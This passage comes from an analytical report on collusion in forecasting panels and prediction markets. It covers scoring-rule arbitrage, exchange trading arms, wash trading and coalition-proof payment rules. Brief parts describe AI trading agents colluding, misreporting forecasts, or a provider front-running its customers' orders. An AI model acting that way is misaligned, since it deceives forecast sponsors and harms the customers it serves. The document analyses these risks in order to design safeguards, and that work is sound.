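The portal needs a separately paid account for each customer. If a sponsor accepted only one report, it would pay $840 or $640, but the portal would still owe its customers $2,380 or $1,780. Where participants can choose how much to stake, however, one large wager at 60% can replace three small ones.

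The profit margin is thin. If customers' beliefs have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the portal keeps $10 per customer on each question. That is about 1% of what the sponsor pays, assuming that honest reports score 0.8 on average. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the portal keeps $40, or about 5%. A portal would therefore earn more from questions about AI catastrophe, on which forecasters disagree widely, than from most others. Chun and Shachter show that when the sponsor scores each person separately, the total surplus is largest if everyone joins, in which case the sponsor sees no disagreement.

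A portal willing to take risks can expect to earn more by reporting its own opinion for every customer, but the sponsor then gets only the portal's opinion. If the portal believes the event has an 80% chance and reports that for all three customers, it makes $500 if the event happens and loses $700 if it does not. By its own estimate, it would earn $260 on average, compared with a guaranteed $140.

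### What members could demand

Customers who found out about the surplus might ask for a share, and some would have more bargaining power than others. Without the forecaster who believes 90%, the surplus would fall from $140 to $5, so that forecaster adds $135. The one who believes 40% adds $60, and the one who believes 50% adds $15. These contributions total $210, which is more than the surplus, so the portal can't pay everyone what they add.

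A rival portal could try to poach the two forecasters who disagree most, since that pair alone generates $125. To keep them, the first portal would have to give up nearly all its profit. But the rival would first need to know who disagrees with whom, and only the first portal has that information.

A fixed joining bonus would keep customers honest, because it doesn't depend on what they report. But the portal could then lose money. If it paid each of the three customers $20 and they turned out to agree, it would lose $60.

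Chun's doctoral thesis, which advises forecasters to accept a place in any coalition, also sets out conditions under which members should invite others. For the quadratic rule, the effect of a newcomer is easy to work out. If c members have an average belief of m, a newcomer who believes p raises the surplus by

c/(c + 1) × (p − m)²

In the example, a fourth forecaster who believes 60% would add nothing to the group's profit, so each member's equal share would fall from $47 to $35. One who believes 10% would raise each share to $82. Members who share equally gain only from inviting people whose belief is below about 35% or above about 85%, while a portal that keeps all the profit gains from anyone whose belief differs from the group's average.

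Chun's finding that members who share the surplus are honest with each other depends on an assumption about what each member expects the others to believe. The portal's contract doesn't require that assumption, so an organiser who keeps all the money may learn the members' beliefs more reliably than a cooperative would.

### Who could play this role

Several kinds of business already stand between forecasters and a sponsor or market, or could do so:

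| Organiser | What it can see | How it earns | Guaranteed profit from disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting portal (hypothetical) | Each customer's probability | The surplus | Yes, if the sponsor scores each account separately |
| Team with a single entry | Each member's probability | Prizes | No |
| Broker | Its customers' orders | Commission or a mark-up | In part, if customers want opposite sides |
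| Market maker | Orders that trade against its quotes | The spread, and sometimes payments from the exchange | In part, if purchases and sales balance |
| Exchange with a trading arm | Every order, and often who placed it | Fees, plus the arm's trading profits | In part, as for a market maker |
| Seller of AI agents (hypothetical as an organiser) | Users' instructions and documents | Subscriptions or fees | Only if it also collects users' winnings |

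Freeman and colleagues also warn that the surplus might attract "hidden intermediaries" like the portal. A portal would work best on a panel that pays members more for higher scores. On Metaculus, it would break the rule that forecasts must be a participant's own work, and prizes that favour top scorers might eliminate the gain.

A sponsor can eliminate the surplus by asking each team for a single forecast, as Metaculus did in one bot tournament. But the sponsor still doesn't learn how much the team's members disagreed or which of them forecasts best.

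### Brokers and market makers

In an order-book market, a broker can offer customers much the same deal as the portal. In the earlier example, the sceptic and the worried trader together lose $4 by trading 100 contracts with bids at 48 cents and offers at 52. A broker could buy the sceptic's contracts at 48 cents and sell them to the worried trader at 52. Both customers would do as well as on the exchange, and the broker would keep the $4 whatever the outcome.

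But the broker must find both customers at about the same time, and it learns less than the portal does because an order doesn't include the customer's probability. It also can't profit from customers who disagree but all want to buy, whereas a portal could.

Brokers have started to arrange large private trades in event contracts. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Completes First Block Trade, Backed by Jump Trading* (2026) describes a six-figure trade from April. Greenlight Commodities brokered it for a Houston hedge fund that wanted a contract on the auction price of California carbon allowances. The trading firm Jump took the other side as a market maker, so the broker did not match two customers with opposing views. Brokered trades of this kind in contracts on AI accidents are hypothetical.

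A market maker earns the same spread by posting public quotes, but its profit is certain only when its purchases and sales balance. Suppose it sells 300 Yes contracts at 52 cents and buys 200 at 48 cents. It earns a certain $8 on the 200 contracts it both bought and sold. The other 100 it sold are a bet against the event, so overall it makes $60 if the event doesn't happen and loses $40 if it does.

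Exchanges may also pay firms to quote prices. In August 2026, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reminded exchanges of their duties when filing plans for these incentives. According to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update* (2026), the staff were concerned about a growing number of deficient filings, particularly for event contracts.

### Trading arms owned by exchanges

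Some exchanges own one of the firms that trade on them. Kalshi's affiliate, Kalshi Trading, offers bets to users in many markets, typically on both sides of a contract. InGame reported that a class action in New York accused Kalshi of "duping" customers by advertising bets between individuals while its affiliate bet against them. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied that having an affiliate on the exchange is "a common and regulated practice" that improves the service for users by providing liquidity.

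This argument has some force for markets on AI risk, where few outside firms may bother to quote prices. A trading arm can narrow the gap between bid and offer, which can bring in analysts who would otherwise stay out.

But an exchange can see orders and customer details that other traders can't. If it passed them to its trading arm, the arm could copy a customer who works at an AI company, or raise its asking price just before a large purchase. This danger is hypothetical, as is the danger that the trading arm's positions would bias the exchange when it interprets a contract. Kalshi advertises that it has no interest in whether traders win or lose, according to Next Event Horizon's *Kalshi Launches Ad Campaign Saying It Bans Insider Trading*. That would stop being true of the corporate group if its affiliate held a large position in the contract on an AI research pause, whose rules don't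 define a pause.

The CFTC proposed rules on such conflicts on 30 July 2026. In *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026), the agency says common ownership may benefit markets, but worries that an exchange might not enforce its rules properly against its own affiliate. US exchanges must already have rules to minimise conflicts of interest and must give traders impartial access. Davis Polk's *Vertical integrity* attributes the proposal to the recent growth of affiliated firms, particularly in prediction markets and digital-asset derivatives.

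The CFTC's proposal would ban an exchange's affiliates from trading there for their own profit, with an exception for market makers. According to O'Boyle (2026) in *CFTC Rule Proposal*, an affiliate using that exception would have to quote prices to both buyers and sellers continuously, let unaffiliated members' orders trade before its own, and avoid betting on one side. A commentator quoted in Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rulemaking Concerning Affiliations* adds that the exchange could not give its affiliate better fees, priority or access, and would have to keep its staff, technology and offices separate.

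If the trading arm had to go last, it would earn most of its money where nobody else offers as good a price, which is also where extra liquidity is most useful. The ban on taking sides is harder to apply, because a market maker that has sold 100 more contracts than it bought has a bet on the outcome, even if it didn't want one. O'Boyle notes that it is unclear how the CFTC would enforce parts of the rule.

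The proposal could change substantially, since it includes 77 questions for the public, some about outright bans. The CFTC (2026) accepted comments until 5 October.

Kalshi also has an affiliated broker, Kinetic Markets, which plans to serve hedge funds and trading firms. Solidus Labs, which sells software for detecting market abuse, monitors both the exchange and the broker. A group that owns an exchange, a broker and a trading arm could see its customers' identities, orders and positions, which is most of the information available to the portal apart from their exact probabilities. Under the proposal, an exchange could not be the lead financial examiner of its own broker. Several exchange operators, including CME, ICE and Cboe, had told the CFTC they supported this restriction.

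### Sellers of AI models and trading agents

A company whose AI agents trade for many customers could learn more than a broker could, because customers may give their agents documents and explain their reasoning. To earn the guaranteed surplus, the company would have to collect the sponsor's payments and pay each customer separately. Its customers would also have to disagree with each other, which they may rarely do if they all rely on the same model.

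Even when the customers agree, the company could profit from pooling their information. Suppose three customers start at 50%, and each gives their own agent a different, independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each agent alone would report 67%, so there is no surplus from disagreement. A company that combined the evidence would put the odds at 8 to 1, or 89%.

If the company reported 89% on all three accounts and paid the customers as though it had reported 67%, it would gain about $296 if the event happened and lose about $1,037 if it did not. At odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the event, it would gain $148 on average. The sponsor would also get a better forecast than the separate agents would have given. In a market, the company could instead buy for itself before its customers' orders arrived, leaving them to pay higher prices.

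This organiser is hypothetical. So is a further conflict of interest, specific to AI questions, in which the company that supplies the agents is also the subject of the contract. If a developer's model trades on whether that developer will pause training, the developer has reasons to care about the price beyond those of a carbon-market broker.

### Wash trading on Polymarket

An exchange that earns more when people trade more may be reluctant to look closely at linked accounts. The best evidence for this comes from wash trading, which US law prohibits. In wash trading, linked accounts trade with each other to inflate the recorded volume without changing their combined position.

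*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), first publicised by Columbia University researchers in November 2025, examined every order-book trade on Polymarket from November 2022 to mid-October 2025. Its method gives each wallet a starting score based on how often it closes its positions. It then repeatedly updates each wallet's score to a weighted average of its starting score and its trading partners' current scores, until the scores stabilise.

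A genuine market maker also closes its positions often, but it trades with ordinary bettors, whose low scores pull its score down. Wallets that open and close positions almost only with each other keep scores close to 1. The researchers count trades between high-scoring wallets as probable wash trades.

By this measure, wash trading made up nearly 25% of the volume in Polymarket's history. The weekly share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose to about 20% in early October. The share varied by subject, from 45% of volume in sports markets to 3% in cryptocurrency markets. The reported volume of an AI market may therefore exaggerate how many people's trades set its price.

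One group of 200 wallets, all with names beginning "MAY", traded over 116 million shares almost entirely among themselves and lost a total of $57.86. In a market on the election margin in Pennsylvania, two of them passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour.

The researchers stress that their figures are estimates, since nobody has a definitive list of wash trades to check them against. But they found direct transfers of money between suspect wallets, which supports the view that many had the same owner.

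Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time, so the study doesn't directly test a platform paid by volume. Free trading probably made the problem worse, since a fee of one cent a share would have cost the MAY wallets $1.16 million. Sirolly and colleagues also point to the lack of identity checks and users' hopes of receiving free cryptocurrency tokens in proportion to their past trading.

Polymarket could still gain from high volume, which new users and investors treat as a sign of success. In 2023 it blocked wallets from trading with themselves, but large clusters of apparently linked wallets kept trading with each other. Sirolly and colleagues review research on cryptocurrency exchanges that found higher estimates of wash trading where exchanges compete more intensely.

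Exchanges reply that they lose business if customers distrust them. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (Mealey's Emerging Securities Litigation, 2026) cites economic research on this incentive. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, made the same argument when he defended the exchange's ban on insider trading. "When people believe a market is unfair, they stop trading," he wrote in a post quoted in DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Steps Up Market Integrity Amid Prediction Market Insider Trading Scrutiny*.

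That incentive is stronger against insiders than against wash traders. Insiders take money from other customers, who may notice and leave. Wash traders usually lose a little money to outsiders who happen to intercept their orders, so other customers have less reason to complain. As Yash Kanoria, a co-author of the study, told Fortune (2025), wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information, so it lacks the benefit that Kalshi claims for its trading arm.

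An exchange that charges fees has a clear reason to stop members of a coalition from matching their trades privately, because it loses the fees. It has less reason to stop a coalition whose members all buy the same contract on the exchange, because they still pay fees. The Columbia method wouldn't reliably catch such a coalition, because it gives a low starting score to wallets that hold their shares until the contract settles. The 13 new wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser, for example, all took the same side, and an exchange would have to trace their money to link them.

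## Can payment rules be made safe against coalitions?

Some strictly proper rules leave a coalition with nothing to gain, although Chun and Shachter doubted that any could. Scoring each forecaster separately always fails, so these rules all tie each person's payment to everyone's reports. The payment depends mostly on other people's forecasts, and the rules still reward some kinds of collusion.

### A rule for forecasts that avoid the extremes

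Freeman and colleagues came close to a solution in 2020. If m forecasters give reports that add up to S, their rule pays forecaster i

(S − m/2)^k + k(x − pᵢ)(S − m/2)^(k−1)

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and k is an even number that the sponsor chooses. For any given reports by the others, this is a strictly proper scoring rule.

The reports of a coalition's members affect its total payment only through their sum. The three forecasters who believe 40%, 50% and 90% therefore gain nothing by all reporting 60%, because the sum is 180% either way. They could gain only by changing the sum. But if k is large enough, raising the sum always costs the coalition money when the event does not happen, and lowering it always costs money when the event happens.

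How large k must be depends on how extreme the reports can get. If every report lies between ε and 1 − ε, the rule is safe whenever

k > (m + 2)/(2ε)

With five forecasters and reports between 10% and 90%, k must exceed 35. Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could then reach about 10¹³ units. A sponsor can divide all the payments by a constant, but this makes most of them negligible. With k at 36 and 10¹³ units worth $1 million, five forecasters who all report 20% would each gain $1.27 if the event does not happen and lose $3.98 if it does. If they all reported 40%, each would have less than a trillionth of a cent at stake. Freeman and colleagues say it is an open question whether a similar rule could respond more to individual reports.

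The probabilities of rare AI catastrophes fall outside the range from 10% to 90%. A forecaster who believes 2% and one who believes 0.1% would both do best to report 10%, the nearest number allowed, so the sponsor could not tell them apart. Allowing reports down to 1% requires a k above 350, and down to 0.1% requires a k above 3,500. By the same rough estimate, the largest payment with a k of 3,500 would have almost 1,400 digits.

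If the sponsor allows extreme reports but keeps k small, coalition arbitrage becomes possible again. Suppose k is 2, three forecasters report 0%, and two report 98%. Each of the two earns 0.27 if the event happens and 1.35 if it does not. If both report 97% instead, each earns 0.28 or 1.40, respectively. (Freeman and colleagues print different amounts for this example because they leave out a factor of k, but the conclusion is the same.) Such a split is unusual on most topics, but individual estimates of extinction risk from AI can be that far apart.

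### Profiting from other people's disagreement

An older line of research concerns betting pools, in which forecasters stake their own money and the sponsor pays nothing. Each participant states a probability, and those who score above the average take money from those who score below it. A participant's net gain is

stake × (others' total stake ÷ everyone's total stake) × (own score − others' average score)

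where the average gives more weight to people with larger stakes.

Chen, Devanur and colleagues showed in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (2014) that one person can make a safe profit in such a pool without knowing anything about the event. Suppose three people report 40%, 50% and 90%, a fourth reports their average, 60%, and everyone stakes $100. Under the quadratic rule, the fourth person scores 0.84 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while the others average 0.793 and 0.593. The difference is 0.047 either way, so the fourth person makes $3.50 whatever the outcome.

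Here an outsider, rather than the coalition, collects the surplus. The outsider doesn't need the exact average, since any report from about 54.6% to 63.7% avoids a loss whichever outcome occurs.

Chen and colleagues remove this opportunity by subtracting the score that a single combined report, such as the average of the others' reports, would have earned, rather than the average of the others' scores. A participant who reports 60% then gains nothing, and anyone who reports something else loses money in one of the two outcomes. The sponsor keeps the difference and, in the example with four people, makes $9.33 whether or not the event happens.

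But this change stops only individuals. If two of four participants put the probability at 40% and 80% but both report 60%, they still gain about $5.33 in either outcome on stakes of $100 each, eight-ninths of what they would have gained if the sponsor had subtracted nothing. With m participants and equal stakes, the subtraction removes 1/(m − 1)² of a coalition's gain.

### Making only the coalition's average count

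That fraction suggests a remedy, which is to multiply the subtracted score by (m − 1)². Neyman and Roughgarden did this in 2021 and so answered Chun and Shachter's question. On the scale where a perfect quadratic score is 1, their rule pays each forecaster

own score − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average + a × q

where q is the probability that the others' average gave to what actually happened. The number a is a correction, which must be either below zero or at least 2(m − 1)² when there are two outcomes. Nothing after the forecaster's own score depends on that forecaster's report, so the rule is still strictly proper.

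To see why a coalition can't arbitrage the rule, let uᵢ be a forecaster's shortfall, meaning 1 minus the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Let U be the sum of everyone's shortfalls. The forecaster's own score is 1 − uᵢ². The others' average has a shortfall of (U − uᵢ)/(m − 1), and multiplying its square by (m − 1)² gives (U − uᵢ)². Apart from constants and the correction, the payment is therefore

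(U − uᵢ)² − uᵢ² = U² − 2Uuᵢ

The squares of uᵢ cancel. When c coalition members with a combined shortfall of u_C add up their payments, they get

cU² − 2U × u_C

The coalition can't change the outsiders' shortfalls, so this total and the coalition's share of the correction depend only on u_C, that is, on the members' average report. Members who believe 40%, 50% and 90% again gain nothing by all reporting their average, 60%.

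A coalition that changes its average report still risks a loss. If a is below zero, the coalition's total payment always rises with its combined shortfall. Raising the average reduces the shortfall if the event happens and increases it otherwise, so the coalition loses money if the event happens. Lowering the average loses money if the event does not happen. If a is at least 2(m − 1)², the losing outcomes are reversed, but each change still has one. There is therefore no coalition arbitrage.

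The correction matters only in the rare case where everyone outside a pair gives some outcome a 0% chance. If a were zero, the pair could then earn more in that outcome without losing anything in the other. A sponsor who bans reports of exactly 0% and 100% can leave out the correction. Neyman and Roughgarden also prove their result for questions with more than two outcomes, such as which company will have the best AI model.

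Freeman and colleagues' rule with k = 2 is the same rule, up to a constant, with a = m(m − 1). Their example fails because a is 20 for five forecasters, and the permitted values are below 0 or at least 32.

The rule's drawback grows quickly with the size of the panel. For 100 forecasters, the factor (m − 1)² is 99², or 9,801, so each forecaster's pay depends almost entirely on how accurate the others are. For example, if the others' average rises from 10% to 11% and the event does not happen, a forecaster's payment rises by about 21 times the value of a perfect score, while their own report can never change it by more than one perfect score.

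The sponsor's bill also becomes very uncertain. Suppose a perfect score is worth $1, the correction is close to zero and all 100 forecasters put the risk of an AI accident at 10%. The sponsor would pay each of them $7,840 more if the accident happened than if it didn't, a difference of $784,000 in total. To reduce the total difference to $10,000, the sponsor would have to cut the value of a perfect score to about 1.3 cents. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% but reports 20% would then expect to lose about a hundredth of a cent.

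A sponsor also wouldn't want to reward forecasters for an accident, especially if some work at AI companies. Setting a to 2(m − 1)² solves this, because each forecaster would then receive about $7,840 less if the accident happened. But the amount at risk is just as large.

### Lies that every member expects to pay off

Neyman and Roughgarden's rule prevents arbitrage but still allows expected arbitrage, in which every coalition member expects a lie to be profitable on average.

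*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which every forecaster is certain that an event will happen and the correction is just below zero. If all of them report 0% instead of 100%, each expects to earn much more. With 100 forecasters, the gain is about 9,800 times the value of a perfect score. They would lose a similar amount if the event didn't happen, which they all consider impossible, so this isn't arbitrage.

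Forecasters don't need to be certain, or to control the whole panel. Suppose two of five forecasters both believe that an AI accident has a 10% chance, and the other three report 30% on average. With the correction close to zero, the pair's total payment, leaving out fixed amounts, is:

| | Accident happens | No accident | Expected by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 10% | 16.38 | 1.98 | 3.42 |
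| Both report 100% | 8.82 | 5.22 | 5.58 |

The pair expects to gain 2.16, more than twice the value of a perfect score, by claiming that an accident is certain, which would raise the panel's average from 22% to 58%. With *a* set to 32 instead, the pair would expect to gain 1.04 by both reporting 0%, so the sponsor's choice of correction determines the direction in which this pair misreports the risk.

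Unlike the ordinary surplus, this gain doesn't require members to disagree. Two accounts that use the same AI model would gain little by colluding under the quadratic rule, but they could do well under Neyman and Roughgarden's, as could one person with two accounts. The rule assumes that forecasters care only about average earnings. Cautious people might refuse such a gamble, but a company that takes it on hundreds of questions could expect its gains and losses to even out.

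Neyman also showed that each member expects to benefit if they split the change in the group's total equally, as the three forecasters did with their surplus. Neyman left open whether any strictly proper rule prevents this.

### Random pairing

In September 2024, Edwards claimed to have found two payment rules that are safe against coalitions. In one, Scoring Pairs, the sponsor matches forecasters at random and pays each their own score minus their partner's. If two colluders are matched with each other, their payments add up to zero whatever they report, so the pair gains nothing by lying.

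The proof does not cover colluders who are matched with outsiders, and a small example shows that this is a serious gap. Suppose two of four forecasters put the event's probability at 40% and 80% and agree to report 60%. The four can be paired in three ways. In one, the colluders face each other and gain nothing. In the other two, each faces an outsider, and the colluders' combined score rises by the usual 0.08 whether or not the event happens, while the outsiders' scores stay the same. The colluders therefore have a two-thirds chance of gaining 0.08 and no chance of losing, so the rule permits ordinary arbitrage as well as expected arbitrage.

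If k of m forecasters collude, each colluder has a probability of (m − k)/(m − 1) of being paired with an outsider. On average, the coalition keeps that same share of its ordinary surplus, so 10 colluders among 100 forecasters keep 91% and 50 keep 51%. Random pairing gives each forecaster the same expected payment as subtracting everyone else's average score, and Chun and Shachter had already shown that a coalition can profit from competitive schemes of that kind. Edwards's other design, Scoring Rings, leaves a coalition the same share on average.

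This check is new and not a published correction, but Edwards withdrew the paper on 25 November 2024. The public record includes no reason for the withdrawal. Neyman's question still appears to be open.

### Rules that ask forecasters for less

A sponsor can avoid both kinds of arbitrage by giving up strict properness. Freeman and colleagues describe a rule that pays $1 to everyone whose report was on the right side of 50%. A coalition that moves more of its members to one side of 50% earns less if the outcome favors the other side.

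The sponsor can choose a different threshold by changing the payments. Suppose a government would act only if the chance of a serious AI accident exceeded 5%. It could pay $1 to those who said "below 5%" if there was no accident, and $19 to those who said "above 5%" if there was one. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 2% expects 98 cents for the honest answer and 38 cents for the other. A forecaster who thinks it is 10% expects $1.90 for answering honestly and 90 cents for saying "below 5%".

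This rule also prevents expected arbitrage. If a coalition wants more of its members to answer "above", at least one member who believes the chance is below 5% must agree, and that member expects the group to lose money. The same holds if the coalition wants more of its members to answer "below": at least one member who believes the chance is above 5% must agree, and expects the group to lose money.

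But the government learns only which side of 5% each person is on, and a forecaster who thinks the probability is 0.1% has no reason to report that rather than 4%. Freeman and colleagues prove that a sponsor who scores each person separately can't offer a third option without making arbitrage possible again. Suppose a quadratic rule accepts only 0%, 50% and 100%. Two people who report 0% and 100% earn a total of 1 whatever happens, but they would earn 1.5 if they both reported 50%.

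Separate groups with separate thresholds don't solve this if the groups can collude. Suppose one group has a threshold of 1%, with payments of $99 and $1, and another has a threshold of 10%, with payments of $9 and $1. A member of the first group puts the chance of an accident at 0.5%, and a member of the second puts it at 30%. If both give the opposite of their honest answers, together they earn $90 more if the accident happens and the same amount if it doesn't.

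Freeman and colleagues' other simple rule pays everyone the score of the panel's median report. A coalition can change its pay only by moving the median, which lowers its pay in one outcome. Expected arbitrage also fails. Members who believe the chance is higher than the median are already above it, so they can't raise it by raising their own reports. Members below the median could agree to raise it, but that would move it away from their own beliefs.

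An honest report is never worse than a lie under this rule, and it is better when the forecaster's own number could be the median. The rule therefore gives forecasters a reason to report an exact probability, which the threshold rule does not. It also suits sponsors who publish medians, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its expert panel.

But the median rule pays the best and worst forecasters the same. In a panel of 101, one person's research will rarely change the median, so people have little reason to do any. The sponsor can still rank forecasters by their individual reports, but forecasters who care about their rank then have an incentive that the median rule doesn't control.

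Freeman and colleagues combine the two rules to reward good forecasters and encourage exact answers. With a threshold of 50% and m forecasters, they add up to $1/(m + 1), depending on the median's score, to each person's threshold payment. The addition has to be small, or forecasters could gain by coordinating their reports. If the sponsor paid up to $1 for each part, three forecasters who report 100%, 100% and 0% would earn $5 in total if the event happens and $1 if it does not. If they all reported 50% instead, they would earn more in both cases, $5.25 and $2.25. In a panel of 100, the safe addition is less than one cent for every dollar of threshold payment.

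The combined rule prevents arbitrage but not expected arbitrage. Suppose two colluders believe 49.9% and 90%, and an outsider reports 70%. If both colluders report 50%, the one who believes 49.9% expects almost no loss from crossing the threshold and a gain from the lower median. The one who believes 90% expects a loss from the lower median but a much larger gain from the threshold payments. Both therefore expect their total payment to rise.

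### Sealed reports

No payment rule solves the whole problem, so a sponsor of AI forecasts also has to control who takes part and what they can see. A simple measure is to keep reports secret until the deadline. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* points out that someone can't profit by reporting the others' average without knowing it. A site that publishes a running community forecast reveals that average.

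Secrecy also matters for AI agents that learn from each other. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the standard betting pool makes honest prediction optimal only if participants don't change their beliefs. Agents that revise their beliefs after seeing other reports may do better by predicting dishonestly. The paper proposes a pool designed to keep honest prediction optimal whatever the agents believe about each other.

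*Foresight Arena* (2026), a test of AI forecasting agents on Polymarket questions, seals forecasts in two steps. Before the deadline, each agent combines its forecasts with a secret number, computes a digital fingerprint of the result and posts the fingerprint on a public blockchain. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the fingerprint. After the deadline, the agent reveals the forecasts and the secret number, and a program checks that they produce the same fingerprint, so the agent can't change its forecasts in between.

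This stops agents from copying competitors, but it doesn't stop partners from submitting a forecast they agreed on in advance. It may even help them, because public fingerprints make cheating easy to detect. An agent can show a partner its forecasts and secret number before the deadline, and the partner can check them against the public fingerprint. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), stable collusion requires members to detect and punish cheating.

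A sponsor could instead collect reports privately, let forecasters change them until the deadline and never publish them under individual names. Partners would then find it hard to trust each other. Suppose the pair who believe 40% and 80% agree to report 60%, and each gets an honest forecaster's pay plus half of the 0.08 surplus. If one of them secretly reports honestly, the cheat's expected gain doubles from 0.04 to 0.08. The sponsor should also pay for many questions at once, since a separate payment for each question would reveal what someone had reported.

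When reports are private, the public can't check the sponsor's calculations or see how named experts forecast on particular questions. Privacy also doesn't stop coordination by a portal that submits forecasts for its customers, or by one person who controls several accounts, since neither has to trust a partner.

### A fixed panel of known people

Identity checks can stop one person from posing as many. A sponsor that invites a fixed list of people and verifies their identities also knows how many forecasters it has, as Neyman and Roughgarden's rule requires. Real people can still collude, and members of a small panel may find it easier to identify each other. A participant can also recruit friends who submit whatever they are told.

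Open contests can't check identities thoroughly, especially when the participants are AI agents, but they can pay in proportion to the money each account stakes instead of paying each account the same. In the standard betting pool, a person who splits a $100 stake among ten accounts and gives the same forecast on all of them earns what one account would. Vaughan, Chen and colleagues prove in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* that the version with the quadratic score is essentially the only pool that has this protection along with a few other basic properties, such as treating all participants alike.

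Many of the pools that Chen and colleagues designed to stop individuals from profiting without risk also keep the protection against fake accounts. But neither safeguard stops people with different beliefs from agreeing on a common report. Tying payments to stakes also gives wealthy participants more influence and excludes experts who can't or won't bet.

### Disclosure and position limits

Asking forecasters to name their employer, their funder and any AI model they rely on helps a sponsor avoid counting one opinion many times. Suppose ten accounts that use the same model put a risk at 2%, and five unrelated people put it at 12%. The plain average is 5.3%. If the sponsor counts the ten accounts as one forecaster, the average is 10.3%. The best estimate may lie between the two, because the ten owners may have given the model different evidence.

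Disclosure also lets a sponsor check whether people with the same funder consistently forecast higher or lower than everyone else, but not whether they coordinated or just share a belief. Forecasters who want more influence have a reason to hide their connections, and a sponsor can verify who employs them more easily than whether they used a chatbot. A sponsor also can't use disclosure to detect a coalition whose members have no employer, funder or model in common.

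In a market, position limits restrict how far one wealthy trader can push the price. In the earlier example, a coalition that buys at any price needs 5.3% of the money to hold a contract at 10% when everyone else believes the probability is 5%. If traders have $100,000 in the market and nobody may invest more than $500, the coalition needs 11 accounts, which is a modest obstacle if accounts are easy to open. An exchange that knows which accounts share an employer or funder could apply one limit to the whole group.

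Limits on groups also restrict colleagues who trade on good evidence, and any limit restricts the traders who correct a false price. A sponsor could set a higher limit for trades that move the price back towards a sealed panel's forecast, but then a coalition on the panel could influence the market as well.

Even with these measures, the sponsor cannot tell whether a team that agrees on 60% has pooled its evidence or just averaged its members' forecasts. To find out, the sponsor can collect a sealed forecast from each member before the team talks, another afterwards, and a note of any evidence that changed their mind. It could pay a flat fee for the early forecasts, so that members gain nothing by coordinating them. If three people start at 40%, 50% and 90% and all end at 60% without citing new evidence, the sponsor should treat them as still disagreeing.
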